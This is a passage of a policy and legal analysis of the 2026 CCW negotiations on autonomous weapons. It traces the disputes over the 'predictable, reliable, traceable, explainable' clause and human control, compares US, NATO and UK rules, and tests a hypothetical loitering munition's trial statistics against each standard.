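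The proposals would classify the same weapons differently. A radar-hunting munition with a good abort link might fail the ICRC's test because its user does not know which radar it will strike, but the link would keep it off China's list. The American draft would allow it if someone could use it lawfully somewhere, such as over open sea.

### From eleven principles to a rolling text

The GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019 do not mention predictability. That year's report discusses control partly in terms of its loss, listing the "risk of loss of control of the system" among the risks that states should consider. Russia tried to add this passage to the new text in September 2026, arguing that everyone had already agreed to it.

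Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, presented a first rolling text at the second session that year. The group then spent two and a half years on it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and revisions of one part from September 2025. That month, a group of states said in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) that the text was already a sufficient basis for fulfilling the mandate. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four more drafts before the final report: rolling texts from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft final report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September.

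The December version begins with a warning from the GGE on LAWS that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. Wording could therefore be dropped from one draft and restored in another. The requirement that weapons be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" appeared in an earlier rolling text, was removed, and returned as paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. In den Bosch suggested changes to it in August, when it was numbered 40(c) on the screen in Geneva. It became 39(c) again when he deleted another paragraph.

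| Version in 2026 | What the clause required |
|---|---|
| Draft final report, 7 July | All four qualities, to an "adequate" degree. The weapon's operation had to be predictable, but the clause omitted its effects. |
| Chair's suggestions, August | All four qualities, with no qualifier. Both functioning and effects had to be predictable. |
| Revised draft, 3 September | The weapon had to be "adequately" reliable, and also predictable and traceable. "Explainable" was gone. |

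In den Bosch removed "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous. But the clause looked stricter without the word, and many of the objections on 2 September were to this apparent strictness.

### The debate of 2 September

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of a morning meeting. It prints LAWS as "laws" throughout and drops some subparagraph letters, so it records the delegations' arguments more reliably than their exact wording.

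Russia objected that it still did not understand what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of IHL. It did not know what those two would require of a weapon's designers.

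Pakistan gave the fullest answer. Under another paragraph of the draft, people were to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with IHL. They can do this only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do (predictability), and they can rely on their judgement only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Traceability and explainability matter afterwards. Pakistan argued that without them nobody could investigate a suspected violation or hold individuals accountable. Brazil divided the four criteria in the same way.

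The first half of Pakistan's argument is hard to answer, and Switzerland made the same point more bluntly the next day by asking how anyone could comply with IHL without being able to predict a weapon's effects. The second half goes too far because, as some specialists in SIPRI's exercise pointed out, an army can establish who approved a weapon and who launched it without explaining the software. Investigators need traceability mostly to find out whether the person or the machine was at fault, which is still a good reason to require it.

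According to the United Nations transcript, Britain observed that afternoon that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use all three terms widely. It was particularly worried about "traceable", which delegates tended to take to mean tracing an attack back to a responsible person, whereas in technical usage it means reconstructing a system's data and the logic behind its outputs. Britain proposed referring only to explainability.

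The lack of a legal meaning is a reason to write definitions, as the CCW has done before. Its 1996 mines protocol defines self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation, which are also engineering terms. On 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions for all four words. Predictability, for instance, would mean reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This would have answered part of Russia's complaint. But the definition covers only the machine, not its effects on people near the target, and does not specify who must anticipate them.

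### How predictable is "adequately predictable"?

Türkiye wanted "adequately" restored, arguing that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. It said the new clause, read literally, might require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including one with a human operator. France, Singapore and Australia also wanted a qualifier, and Britain suggested "sufficiently". France added that full explainability may not always be possible or necessary for weapons that use machine learning.

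No supporter of the clause was asking for certainty, as Pakistan later said, so a qualifier is harmless in that respect. But "adequately" does not specify what the predictability has to be adequate for. A manufacturer might consider a munition adequately predictable because it usually finds its target, while a commander needs to know what else it might hit.

Australia came closest to settling how much predictability is required. It wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. The required degree then depends on the attack. An hour-long search over empty desert requires less knowledge of the weapon's mistakes than a ten-minute search over a market town. The United Arab Emirates did not want the words to become absolute technical requirements. It had a similar test in mind, that people should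 understand the system well enough to make informed decisions.

The United States had a more basic objection to the clause, arguing that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon and that the group should connect any such requirement to the existing rules on attacks. In its own version, states "should, as appropriate" ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, by testing how reliably the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

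The American version has a clear purpose, which the chair's lacked, and it covers effects. But the only property it names for testing is reliability, and reliability tests can reveal little about whether a weapon's effects are predictable. A landmine's effects, for example, are no easier to foresee if it works every time. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets each state decide when the duty applies.

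This reflected a disagreement between what the Philippines described as two camps. One holds that existing IHL is sufficient and that the text should restate it, while the other wants additional safeguards because of what is new about these weapons. Ireland, in the second camp, called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Ireland and the ICRC cited the mines protocol, which restates general rules in one article and then adds specific requirements for mines, some of them about design. This is a good precedent, since the group's mandate was to take existing protocols into account. But in 1996 states could at least agree on what to measure, and the precedent does not oblige anyone to agree to new requirements.

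### Testing in "realistic" simulations

Clause 40(a), on testing, caused a smaller dispute. Earlier drafts had called for realistic simulations, and the chair removed "realistic" because nobody had settled what it meant. He also wanted to prevent states from using the battlefield as a testing ground.

Russia proposed simulations "in the operational environment", which could be read as allowing tests during actual operations, and Brazil warned against any such wording. Ireland wanted the word "realistic" restored because, it argued, purely virtual tests would not be enough. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Britain suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", since testers might be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways.

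The ICRC's compromise was that simulations should, as far as feasible, be representative of the expected operational environment and able to assess the weapon's performance in it. India, Singapore and Mexico supported this or could accept it. "Representative" is the better word because testers can check it against a list of conditions. For example, if the army expects fog on half its missions, about half the simulated flights should have fog. By the next afternoon, Russia was proposing "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments", which is a similar idea.

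### The clause on 3 September

The revised draft arrived on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said he had tried to clarify what the concepts required, because some states saw them as undefined while many others considered them very important. He had kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", although Britain had suggested the opposite.

His choice has some merit. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a munition logs what its sensors detected and what its software matched, but it is much harder to check whether an explanation of a neural network is true. Still, Chile, Peru, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots all regretted the loss.

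That afternoon's United Nations transcript records the last public argument over the clause. The United States preferred to delete the clause but was willing to work on the concepts if the group had time. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable". Türkiye welcomed "adequately" before "reliable" but pointed out that "predictable", now in the second half of the sentence, still had no qualifier. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended the clause, and most offered to adjust its wording. Ireland wanted the concepts kept in some form so that later negotiators could carry them forward.

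In den Bosch asked whether anyone had "a magic solution". Nobody did, so with about a day left he set the clause aside for further work.

### What happened to control

Negotiations on the paragraphs about control went more smoothly. Delegations worked on them in informal evening sessions, and by the afternoon of 3 September India thought most of them were in good shape. The paragraphs required control and human judgement to comply with the law, and listed ways to exercise both, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. An earlier version also listed a limit on the number of engagements.

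The speaker from Nottingham University noticed that the changes made that week had removed "human" from before "control" in two places. This could matter because, in the engineer's sense, an onboard computer can also exercise control. Stop Killer Robots thought the text still recognised that people exercise both control and judgement.

The new phrase "as feasible", which applied to the factors people should consider when exercising judgement, worried more delegations and campaigners. Sri Lanka feared that an army in intense fighting could declare human monitoring unfeasible and let the software carry on. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the list of measures as optional. IHL already uses "feasible" in the rules on precautions, so the word is not a loophole in itself. But under IHL, an attacker who cannot take a precaution must still obey the rules on distinction and proportionality.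 A drafter who wants to keep "as feasible" should add that if people cannot exercise enough judgement to attack lawfully, they may not attack.

### The adopted report

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. In den Bosch presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains his summary and the first reactions.

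The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise them and which measures help. Italy noted that control can be direct or indirect. This would cover both a commander who sets limits before launch and an operator with an abort button, so the text leaves open how far one kind of control can replace the other.

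In den Bosch said much less about predictability in his summary. He described a range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. He did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability by name. Understanding anticipated effects is most of what the supporters of the clause wanted, and it is close to the American proposal of 2 September. A lawyer who wants to rely on one of the four words should check that it is in the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, because the drafts changed until the last evening.

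The text on mission parameters seems to have changed in the final hours. On 4 September, before the closing session, Türkiye referred to a subparagraph about weapons acting within mission parameters that a person has authorised. A week later, France said the report left out limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, as well as legal reviews of modified systems, technical requirements for testing, and the practical side of accountability. The lack of limits on changing mission parameters is a serious gap for controllability, since a commander who confines a munition to one valley has little control if the software may extend the boundary.

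The United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye stated several reservations, including that the references to control set no new legal standard. Türkiye understood every "must" as applying to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, and did not accept that these formulations reflect settled customary law. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. One state's statement cannot change what the others agreed to, but it does make it harder to argue later that all 128 parties accepted a new duty of control.

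Others thought the text was too weak. Austria told the committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) makes a similar criticism but describes the report as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What the next drafters have to decide

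Much of the trouble with the predictability clause came from questions the drafts left open. The most basic is who must be able to predict what the weapon will do. Britain wanted the weapon's performance to be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use, which includes engineers as well as commanders. For an attack, the person who decides to activate the weapon matters most. An engineer may know that fog makes a seeker unreliable, but this protects nobody if the officer who launches the weapon in fog was never told.

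The drafters must also specify what that person has to foresee. In den Bosch made the clause much more demanding by adding effects to functioning. A radar-hunting munition could meet the requirement on functioning and still fail the one on effects. Britain's amendment, "anticipated effects", would have weakened the addition, because effects that someone has anticipated are predictable by definition.

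A test before purchase reveals little about a weapon whose software has since changed. To address this, the drafts required a legal review of modifications with a "substantial" impact on targeting or effects. New Zealand pointed out that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. It preferred a review of any modification that *may* affect these functions, and suggested "material" as an alternative. Britain also favoured "material", because weapons reviewers know the term better. Russia wanted to delete the provision as redundant, and the United States would not accept the wording of 3 September, though it had proposed wording of its own. New Zealand's broader wording fits what testers know about machine learning, where retraining to fix one mistake can cause another. It would require a great many reviews, but a state could reduce the work by agreeing beforehand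 on which kinds of update need only a short check.

Australia's link to human judgement works better than a percentage as the legal rule for how much predictability and controllability is required. A percentage would be clear, but the same error rate can be harmless in a desert and disastrous in a town. A state could still use numbers in its own test requirements, with a separate figure for each environment.

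No draft gave an outside body the job of checking. States would test and review their own weapons and were encouraged to exchange practices voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. States are unlikely to give way on this, but they could perhaps agree to publish how they test, even if they keep the results secret. Others could then at least see whether the tests covered bad weather, decoys and civilian traffic.

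The drafters also have to decide what follows if a weapon fails to meet the criteria. Paragraph 39 used "should", so a state with an unpredictable weapon would have had a reason to test and improve it, but no clear duty to stop using it. Paragraph 32 used a prohibition to deal with limiting and anticipating a weapon's effects. The United States could work with the concepts but opposed a new ban in addition to the existing ones. Another paragraph would have forbidden states to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Türkiye objected that IHL governs use, and that bans on production belong in treaties on particular weapons. In den Bosch deleted that paragraph on 3 September because some states would not accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

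A complete ban suits a weapon that is unpredictable everywhere, such as one that rewrites its own targeting rules in flight. For most weapons it would be too blunt, because they are predictable in some places and not in others. A better clause for those would prohibit particular uses:

> A state must not use an autonomous weapon system unless the person who decides to activate it can foresee, for as long as it will be active, what it may attack and what civilian harm may result, well enough to judge that its attacks will be lawful. The state must base that judgement on tests in conditions representative of those expected.

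This version specifies who must foresee what, over what period and for what purpose, and it makes untested conditions a reason not to launch. It sets no numerical threshold, and lawyers would still argue about "well enough". It would also be too strict for a supervised weapon that cannot strike without an operator's approval, because the operator decides after launch and can foresee each strike better than the person who launched the weapon. The drafters could add an exception for such weapons, provided the weapons break off an attack when the link to the operator fails.

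### The review conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. In September, states already disagreed about what should come next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. India preferred to continue deliberating and to discuss how states apply the elements at home. The United States called for several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical issues. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted to leave the forms and methods of human control to each state. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days a year if the new mandate was much like the old one.

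The conference met from 16 November. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the push for a treaty within a year. The talks ended shortly before five on Saturday morning with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus instead of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

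Some news organisations described the outcome as a collapse and others as a beginning. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, described it as a beginning. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, the group will go on drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the resulting text should be legally binding.

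The campaigners lost a deadline for a treaty, but drafting continues, and the drafters can return to the definitions that Russia asked for and the link to IHL that the United States wanted. Both requests are reasonable, and meeting them would test whether the two governments objected to the wording or to having such a rule at all. Either government could still block the text, because adopting it requires consensus.

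Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed human control when they met in Shenzhen that month. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Even a written version would have left most of the drafters' questions open, because an officer who launches a munition is involved in the decision even if nobody can predict its behaviour or recall it.

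## Judging one weapon under the rival standards

Armed forces will decide on new weapons without waiting for the drafters in Geneva. They judge weapons under IHL and their own national rules, some of which are more specific than anything in the September text.

### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. It last updated the policy in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The revision was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but the 90 days ended on 3 September, so a reviewer should check whether a newer text has replaced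 the 2023 one.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the 2012 requirement that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government told the GGE in 2018 that no single level suits every situation, and that the phrase does not have to mean manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to use it.

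Most of the detailed requirements concern predictability, although the word does not appear in the directive. Tests must provide enough confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further operator input.

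The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must minimise failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The glossary adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking, so the definition avoids the problem in Hua's proposal to maximise the probability of lawful conduct. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive does not specify them.

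The directive covers control after launch in less detail. It requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, and it incorporates the Pentagon's "governable" principle on switching off systems that behave in unintended ways. The coming revision may give control more weight. According to CSIS, NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable and describes controllability as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action.

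The directive also calls for technology that is, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In Geneva, the United States preferred to delete a clause with similar terms. These positions are consistent, since a government can set rules for itself that it would refuse as international obligations. But American weapons designers already have to work with such terms, which makes it harder to argue that the terms are too unclear for designers to use.

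Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had removed "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. This did not change the definition's meaning, because the directive defines an operator as a person. In the Geneva text, "human" was similarly removed before "control" in two places, which is more of a concern if that text does not define control.

### NATO and Britain

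NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Reliability requires AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Governability calls for appropriate human interaction with the system, safeguards that catch unintended effects, and a way to switch the system off if it behaves unexpectedly. Both closely resemble their counterparts in the American principles of 2020.

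NATO thus relies on testing and on the ability to stop a system, and has no separate principle of predictability. The phrase "well-defined uses" partly makes up for this, because an army that has tested a weapon only in open country has no evidence that it is reliable in a town. But a radar-hunting munition could be highly reliable within a well-defined use even if nobody knew which radar it would strike. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so a reviewer would apply these principles through national rules.

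British policy gives more weight to control. In its June 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It accepts either supervision during the attack or limits that people set beforehand as forms of this involvement. A weapon with no radio link could therefore be acceptable, but only if its users can foresee what it will do within those limits. This means British policy depends on predictability more than its wording suggests. The statement also includes principles of understanding and reliability, and a November 2024 directive on dependable AI explains how project teams should apply them.

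### How a legal review works

Lawyers conducting a legal review first need to identify the munition, its software, its targets and the places where soldiers will normally use it. They then check whether a treaty bans or restricts that kind of weapon. If none does, they apply the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature, or are likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

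Some states also consider the Martens clause, a treaty provision that refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful.

For an ordinary shell, the lawyers can leave most questions about particular attacks to the commander. With an autonomous weapon, they have to ask early on whether a commander *could* obey the rules on attacks when using it as intended. They may approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, such as allowing soldiers to use it only in open country. Such a restriction protects people only if the manual and the training course include it.

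The American directive requires lawyers to complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before the armed forces field the weapon. The early review is useful because changing a design is much cheaper than scrapping a finished weapon, but the lawyers have few test results to go on at that stage.

Every party to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, but probably only about twenty states are publicly known to have a formal procedure. They include Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Britain. Sweden and the United States began reviews in 1974, before the protocol existed, and the United States still conducts them without having joined it. Sweden's review panel includes doctors and engineers as well as lawyers. In Britain, military lawyers conduct the reviews with technical advice.

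### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can often read a state's review procedure but hardly ever the results. The law does not require states to publish their reviews, and publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to give any information about specific weapons and the directive's review process.

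In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's use of AI. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, writes that officials said some weapons and other projects with AI did not closely follow the department's own guidelines. The auditors' review included projects for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

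Other officials are responsible for testing and legal review, so this does not show that any autonomous weapon went without them. But the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the responsible-AI principles, and an office with seven empty posts can hardly check many projects for consistency.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defence bill that would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill would also require human judgement, but it doesn't specify what that would look like.

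### The munition and its test record

A hypothetical loitering munition spends 30 minutes searching 20 km² for armoured vehicles. Its image recogniser is a neural network that does not change after launch. In 400 trials in open country, it misidentified three targets, an error rate of 0.75% with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.9%. Nobody has tested it in a town. An operator can abort an attack over a radio link that works 80% of the time, and the munition carries on if the link fails.

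Two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions from this information because they do not know what "misidentified" means. The munition may have classified civilian lorries as tanks, or it may have classified tanks as lorries and flown past them. If all three mistakes were missed tanks, it made no mistaken attacks in 400 trials, and the upper bound on their rate is about 0.75%. If all three were attacks on lorries, and only 100 of the trials had a lorry in view, the rate in those trials is 3%, with an upper bound of 7.6%.

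The reviewers also need to know what counted as a trial. If each trial was a single vehicle, and the munition passes ten civilian vehicles on a typical search, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 7%.

Suppose the test log shows that each trial was a complete search with a realistic amount of civilian traffic, and that the munition selected a civilian lorry in each of the three failures. The best estimate is then 7.5 mistaken attacks in 1,000 searches, with an upper bound of about 19.

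If the abort link works 80% of the time and operators stop 90% of mistakes when it does, they stop 72% of all mistakes, and the estimate falls from 7.5 to 2.1. But the 90% is an assumption, since the record contains no trials of the operators. The 80% is also uncertain unless testers measured it against the kind of jamming the enemy uses.

The size of the area limits what a survey before launch can achieve. A square of 20 km² is about 4.5 km wide, and a car at 60 km/h crosses it in less than five minutes. So for a 30-minute search, the commander needs to know about traffic on the roads leading into the area as well as inside it.

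### The verdicts in open country

The munition would probably pass a legal review under existing IHL for use in open country. No treaty bans it, armoured vehicles are military by nature, and a commander who knows the area can direct it at lawful targets. The munition resembles Alpha-100, the tank-hunting munition that most specialists in SIPRI's exercise tolerated in an empty combat zone.

The ban on unpredictable weapons that the ICRC proposed in 2021 would probably allow the munition too, but reviewers could disagree about its neural network, because people must be able to sufficiently predict and "explain" a weapon's effects. One reviewer may take "explain" to mean giving the reason for each output, which nobody can do reliably for this recogniser. Another may be satisfied if the manufacturer can state which shapes and heat patterns trigger an attack, and which civilian vehicles come close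 to matching them. The proposal does not define "sufficiently", but the more lenient reading makes better sense because the trials provide direct evidence of the munition's behaviour, and the commander can use a list of triggers.

Under the "adequately predictable" clause of the July draft, the munition would probably pass on predictability and reliability. Traceability is harder because the munition destroys itself when it attacks, so investigators depend on data it sent beforehand. If that data travels over the same link as the abort command, they may have no record of one attack in five. The draft gives reviewers no way to settle whether that is adequate. Because the clause used "should", failing it would not by itself make the munition illegal.

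Under the September text, the reviewer must first decide whether the munition fits the text's characterisation. It does, because the commander names only a category of target and the software picks the vehicle. The munition passes in open country because the commander limits its targets, area and time, and can use the trials to understand its anticipated effects. Accepting Türkiye's view that the text creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL would not change this result, because IHL leads to the same one.

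Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A model of tank is not a specific group, as a particular formation of enemy tanks would be, so the munition is autonomous. Its abort link does not exempt it from senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons that use lethal force apply only to defence, such as protecting a ship from a missile attack, and this munition searches for targets to attack.

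The directive treats some homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided their users follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will see only the targets they have chosen. A commander who wants to avoid senior review could argue that launching such a munition at a tank column known to be in the area is semi-autonomous use. The argument is weak for a 30-minute search of 20 km², because the column may leave and other vehicles may arrive. It would be stronger for a two-minute search of one field. Just Security says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised" and similar terms, and calls for tighter definitions in the revision. A limit on how long and how widely a semi-autonomous weapon may search would settle this case.

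In the senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the munition before formal development. A similar group must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. If the 400 trials used only bare tanks in plain view, the officials should ask for more trials with decoys, camouflage and jamming. They could then approve it for open country. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

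Whether the munition meets a numerical limit depends on how the drafters define the limit. Suppose a treaty allowed mistaken attacks in no more than 1% of searches. The munition passes if the limit applies to the observed rate of 0.75% and fails if it applies to the upper bound of 1.9%. The mines protocol does not specify how much statistical confidence its percentages require, so two reviewers applying a similar treaty in good faith could reach opposite conclusions. To support an upper bound of 1%, the manufacturer could run a new series of 773 trials with no more than three mistakes. But if the munition's true rate is 0.75%, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of passing.

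A limit closer to the mines protocol would cap the share of munitions still live after their 30 minutes. The test record doesn't cover this, so the reviewer cannot give a verdict, but the tests are easy. Testers can put the timer's failure rate below 10% if it works in 29 trials out of 29, and the failure rate of a separate back-up below 1% if it works in 299 out of 299. Together, these two rates correspond to one live munition in 1,000, provided that no single fault, such as a software crash, can disable both devices.

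The next table shows how the verdicts change when one fact about the munition changes and the rest stay the same.

| Standard | Open country | In a town | No abort link | Retrained recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Probably passes. Reviewers may differ over "explain". | Fails | No change | No verdict until testers repeat the trials |
| "Adequately predictable" clause | Probably passes, with doubts about traceability | Fails, but "should" does not forbid use | Still predictable, but hardly traceable | No verdict until testers repeat the trials |
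| September 2026 text | Passes | Fails, because users cannot anticipate the effects | Reviewers may differ over "control" | Users can no longer rely on the old tests |
| American directive | Officials can approve it after tests with countermeasures | Needs new tests and a new senior approval | Reviewers may differ over "governable" | Needs retesting, and new approval if the change is substantial |
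| Limit of 1% on mistaken attacks | Passes on the observed rate, fails on the upper bound | No change, unless each environment needs its own figure | No change | Needs a new series of trials |

### Use in a town

Using the munition in a town makes it fail more of the standards outright than any other single change does. This is partly due to the lack of tests there, and partly because the munition would encounter more civilian vehicles. Even if the recogniser misjudged individual vehicles no more often than in open country, encountering 20 times as many civilian vehicles on each search would raise the chance of a mistaken attack from 0.75% to about 14%.

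It would probably make more mistakes as well. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. A wartime street is full of burnt-out vehicles and rubble, and the enemy hides among them. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

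His experience supports his warning about confusing surroundings, but it is awkward evidence for relying on human judgement, which failed in his case. He also writes mainly about recognising people and their intentions, and a tank is much easier to identify than a man who may be holding a rifle or a broom. Some of the problems he describes would still affect this munition, which might be wasted on a burnt-out tank or mistake a bus under a collapsed roof for an armoured vehicle.

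The more serious problem is that the trials counted only misidentified targets. If the munition correctly identifies a tank beside a block of flats, the attack counts as a success even if it would kill the people inside. Even perfect target recognition would not settle whether that harm is excessive, because the munition cannot judge this and the commander does not know at launch which tank it will choose.

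In a town, the munition therefore falls under a ban on unpredictable weapons, because the ICRC's wording covers a weapon's use as well as its design. It fails the September text for much the same reason. Under the American directive, towns would be a substantially different operational environment, so the earlier approval would not cover use there. About 160 trials without a mistake in towns would give the same 1.9% bound as in open country, but the officials would also have to consider the risk to people near the target.

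Only the numerical limit could give the same verdict as before, if the drafters let a manufacturer rely on results from open country.

Reviewers might still disagree about particular towns. A town that every civilian has left may be a safer place to use the weapon than a busy farming district. Using it there would require tests among buildings and wrecks, and recent evidence that nobody has come back. A reviewer should define the restriction by these conditions rather than by the word "town", which covers both a deserted suburb and a crowded market.

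### Without the abort link

Without the link, the estimate returns to 7.5 mistaken attacks in 1,000 searches, three and a half times as many as with the link and a good operator. Most of the verdicts still stay the same. The commander can foresee the munition's effects at launch just as well as before, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would still allow it. But the munition would fail a separate part of the ICRC's proposal, which requires people to be able to supervise and deactivate a weapon in time.

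The September text gives less guidance here. It requires control and human judgement but allows control to be indirect, and it does not specify when limits set in advance can replace intervention. A reviewer who shares Italy's view could accept the limits on target, area and time as control. Another might object that a school bus could drive into the area after ten minutes and nobody could intervene. The first reviewer has the better case if the weapon is used in an empty desert, and the second if it is used near a main road.

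The directive's requirement for governable systems causes a similar disagreement, because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour but does not specify whether a person must do this during the attack. One reviewer might accept a munition that deactivates itself when it leaves its area or its time runs out. Another might object that the timer wouldn't stop the munition from striking a lorry inside the area, which would also be unintended behaviour. NSPM-11's description of controllability is ambiguous in the same way, since "corrective action" could mean aborting an attack or fixing the software before the next launch.

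If the army has versions of the weapon with and without a link, the reviewer can approve both. The manual should state that the duty to take precautions may require commanders to use the version with a link wherever the link would work.

The lack of a link harms traceability most, because the munition sends no data and investigators have only the wreckage. Designers could add a recorder that survives the explosion, though this adds weight and expense, and the enemy may reach the recorder first.

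### After a software update

Finally, suppose the manufacturer retrains the recogniser to find tanks under camouflage nets. The new version finds more of them, but it may also react to the netting that farmers put over hay and machinery. The 400 trials were run on the old version, so they don't bound the new version's rate of mistaken attacks.

The directive addresses part of this. After any change to the software, testers have to check that critical safety features still work as well as before. If they find the weapon can enter a new operating state, the Pentagon's testing director can order further tests of its behaviour in that state. The directive also requires a system for detecting when changes in the weapon or its surroundings make more tests necessary.

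The directive requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The manufacturer's engineer might argue that the network's structure, the targets and the places where the munition will fly are all unchanged. An independent tester might reply that retraining has changed nearly every number inside the network. Both are correct, and the directive does not define "substantially". The tester's view is safer, because the munition's behavior is what matters, and nobody will know whether it has changed until the new trials are finished.

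The September text has no rule on legal reviews of modified systems, as France complained. A careful reviewer would still ask for new tests, because users who rely on the old results no longer understand the munition's anticipated effects. Under a numerical limit, the manufacturer would also have to start a new series of tests.

Much of the retesting could be cheap. If testers kept the camera footage from the 400 searches, they can run the new software on it in a day or so and compare the results. The footage is useful only if the engineers did not train the new version on it, and it can't show how the munition would have flown if it had turned towards a different vehicle. Rerunning it would still be a good way to find new mistakes before the more expensive flights.

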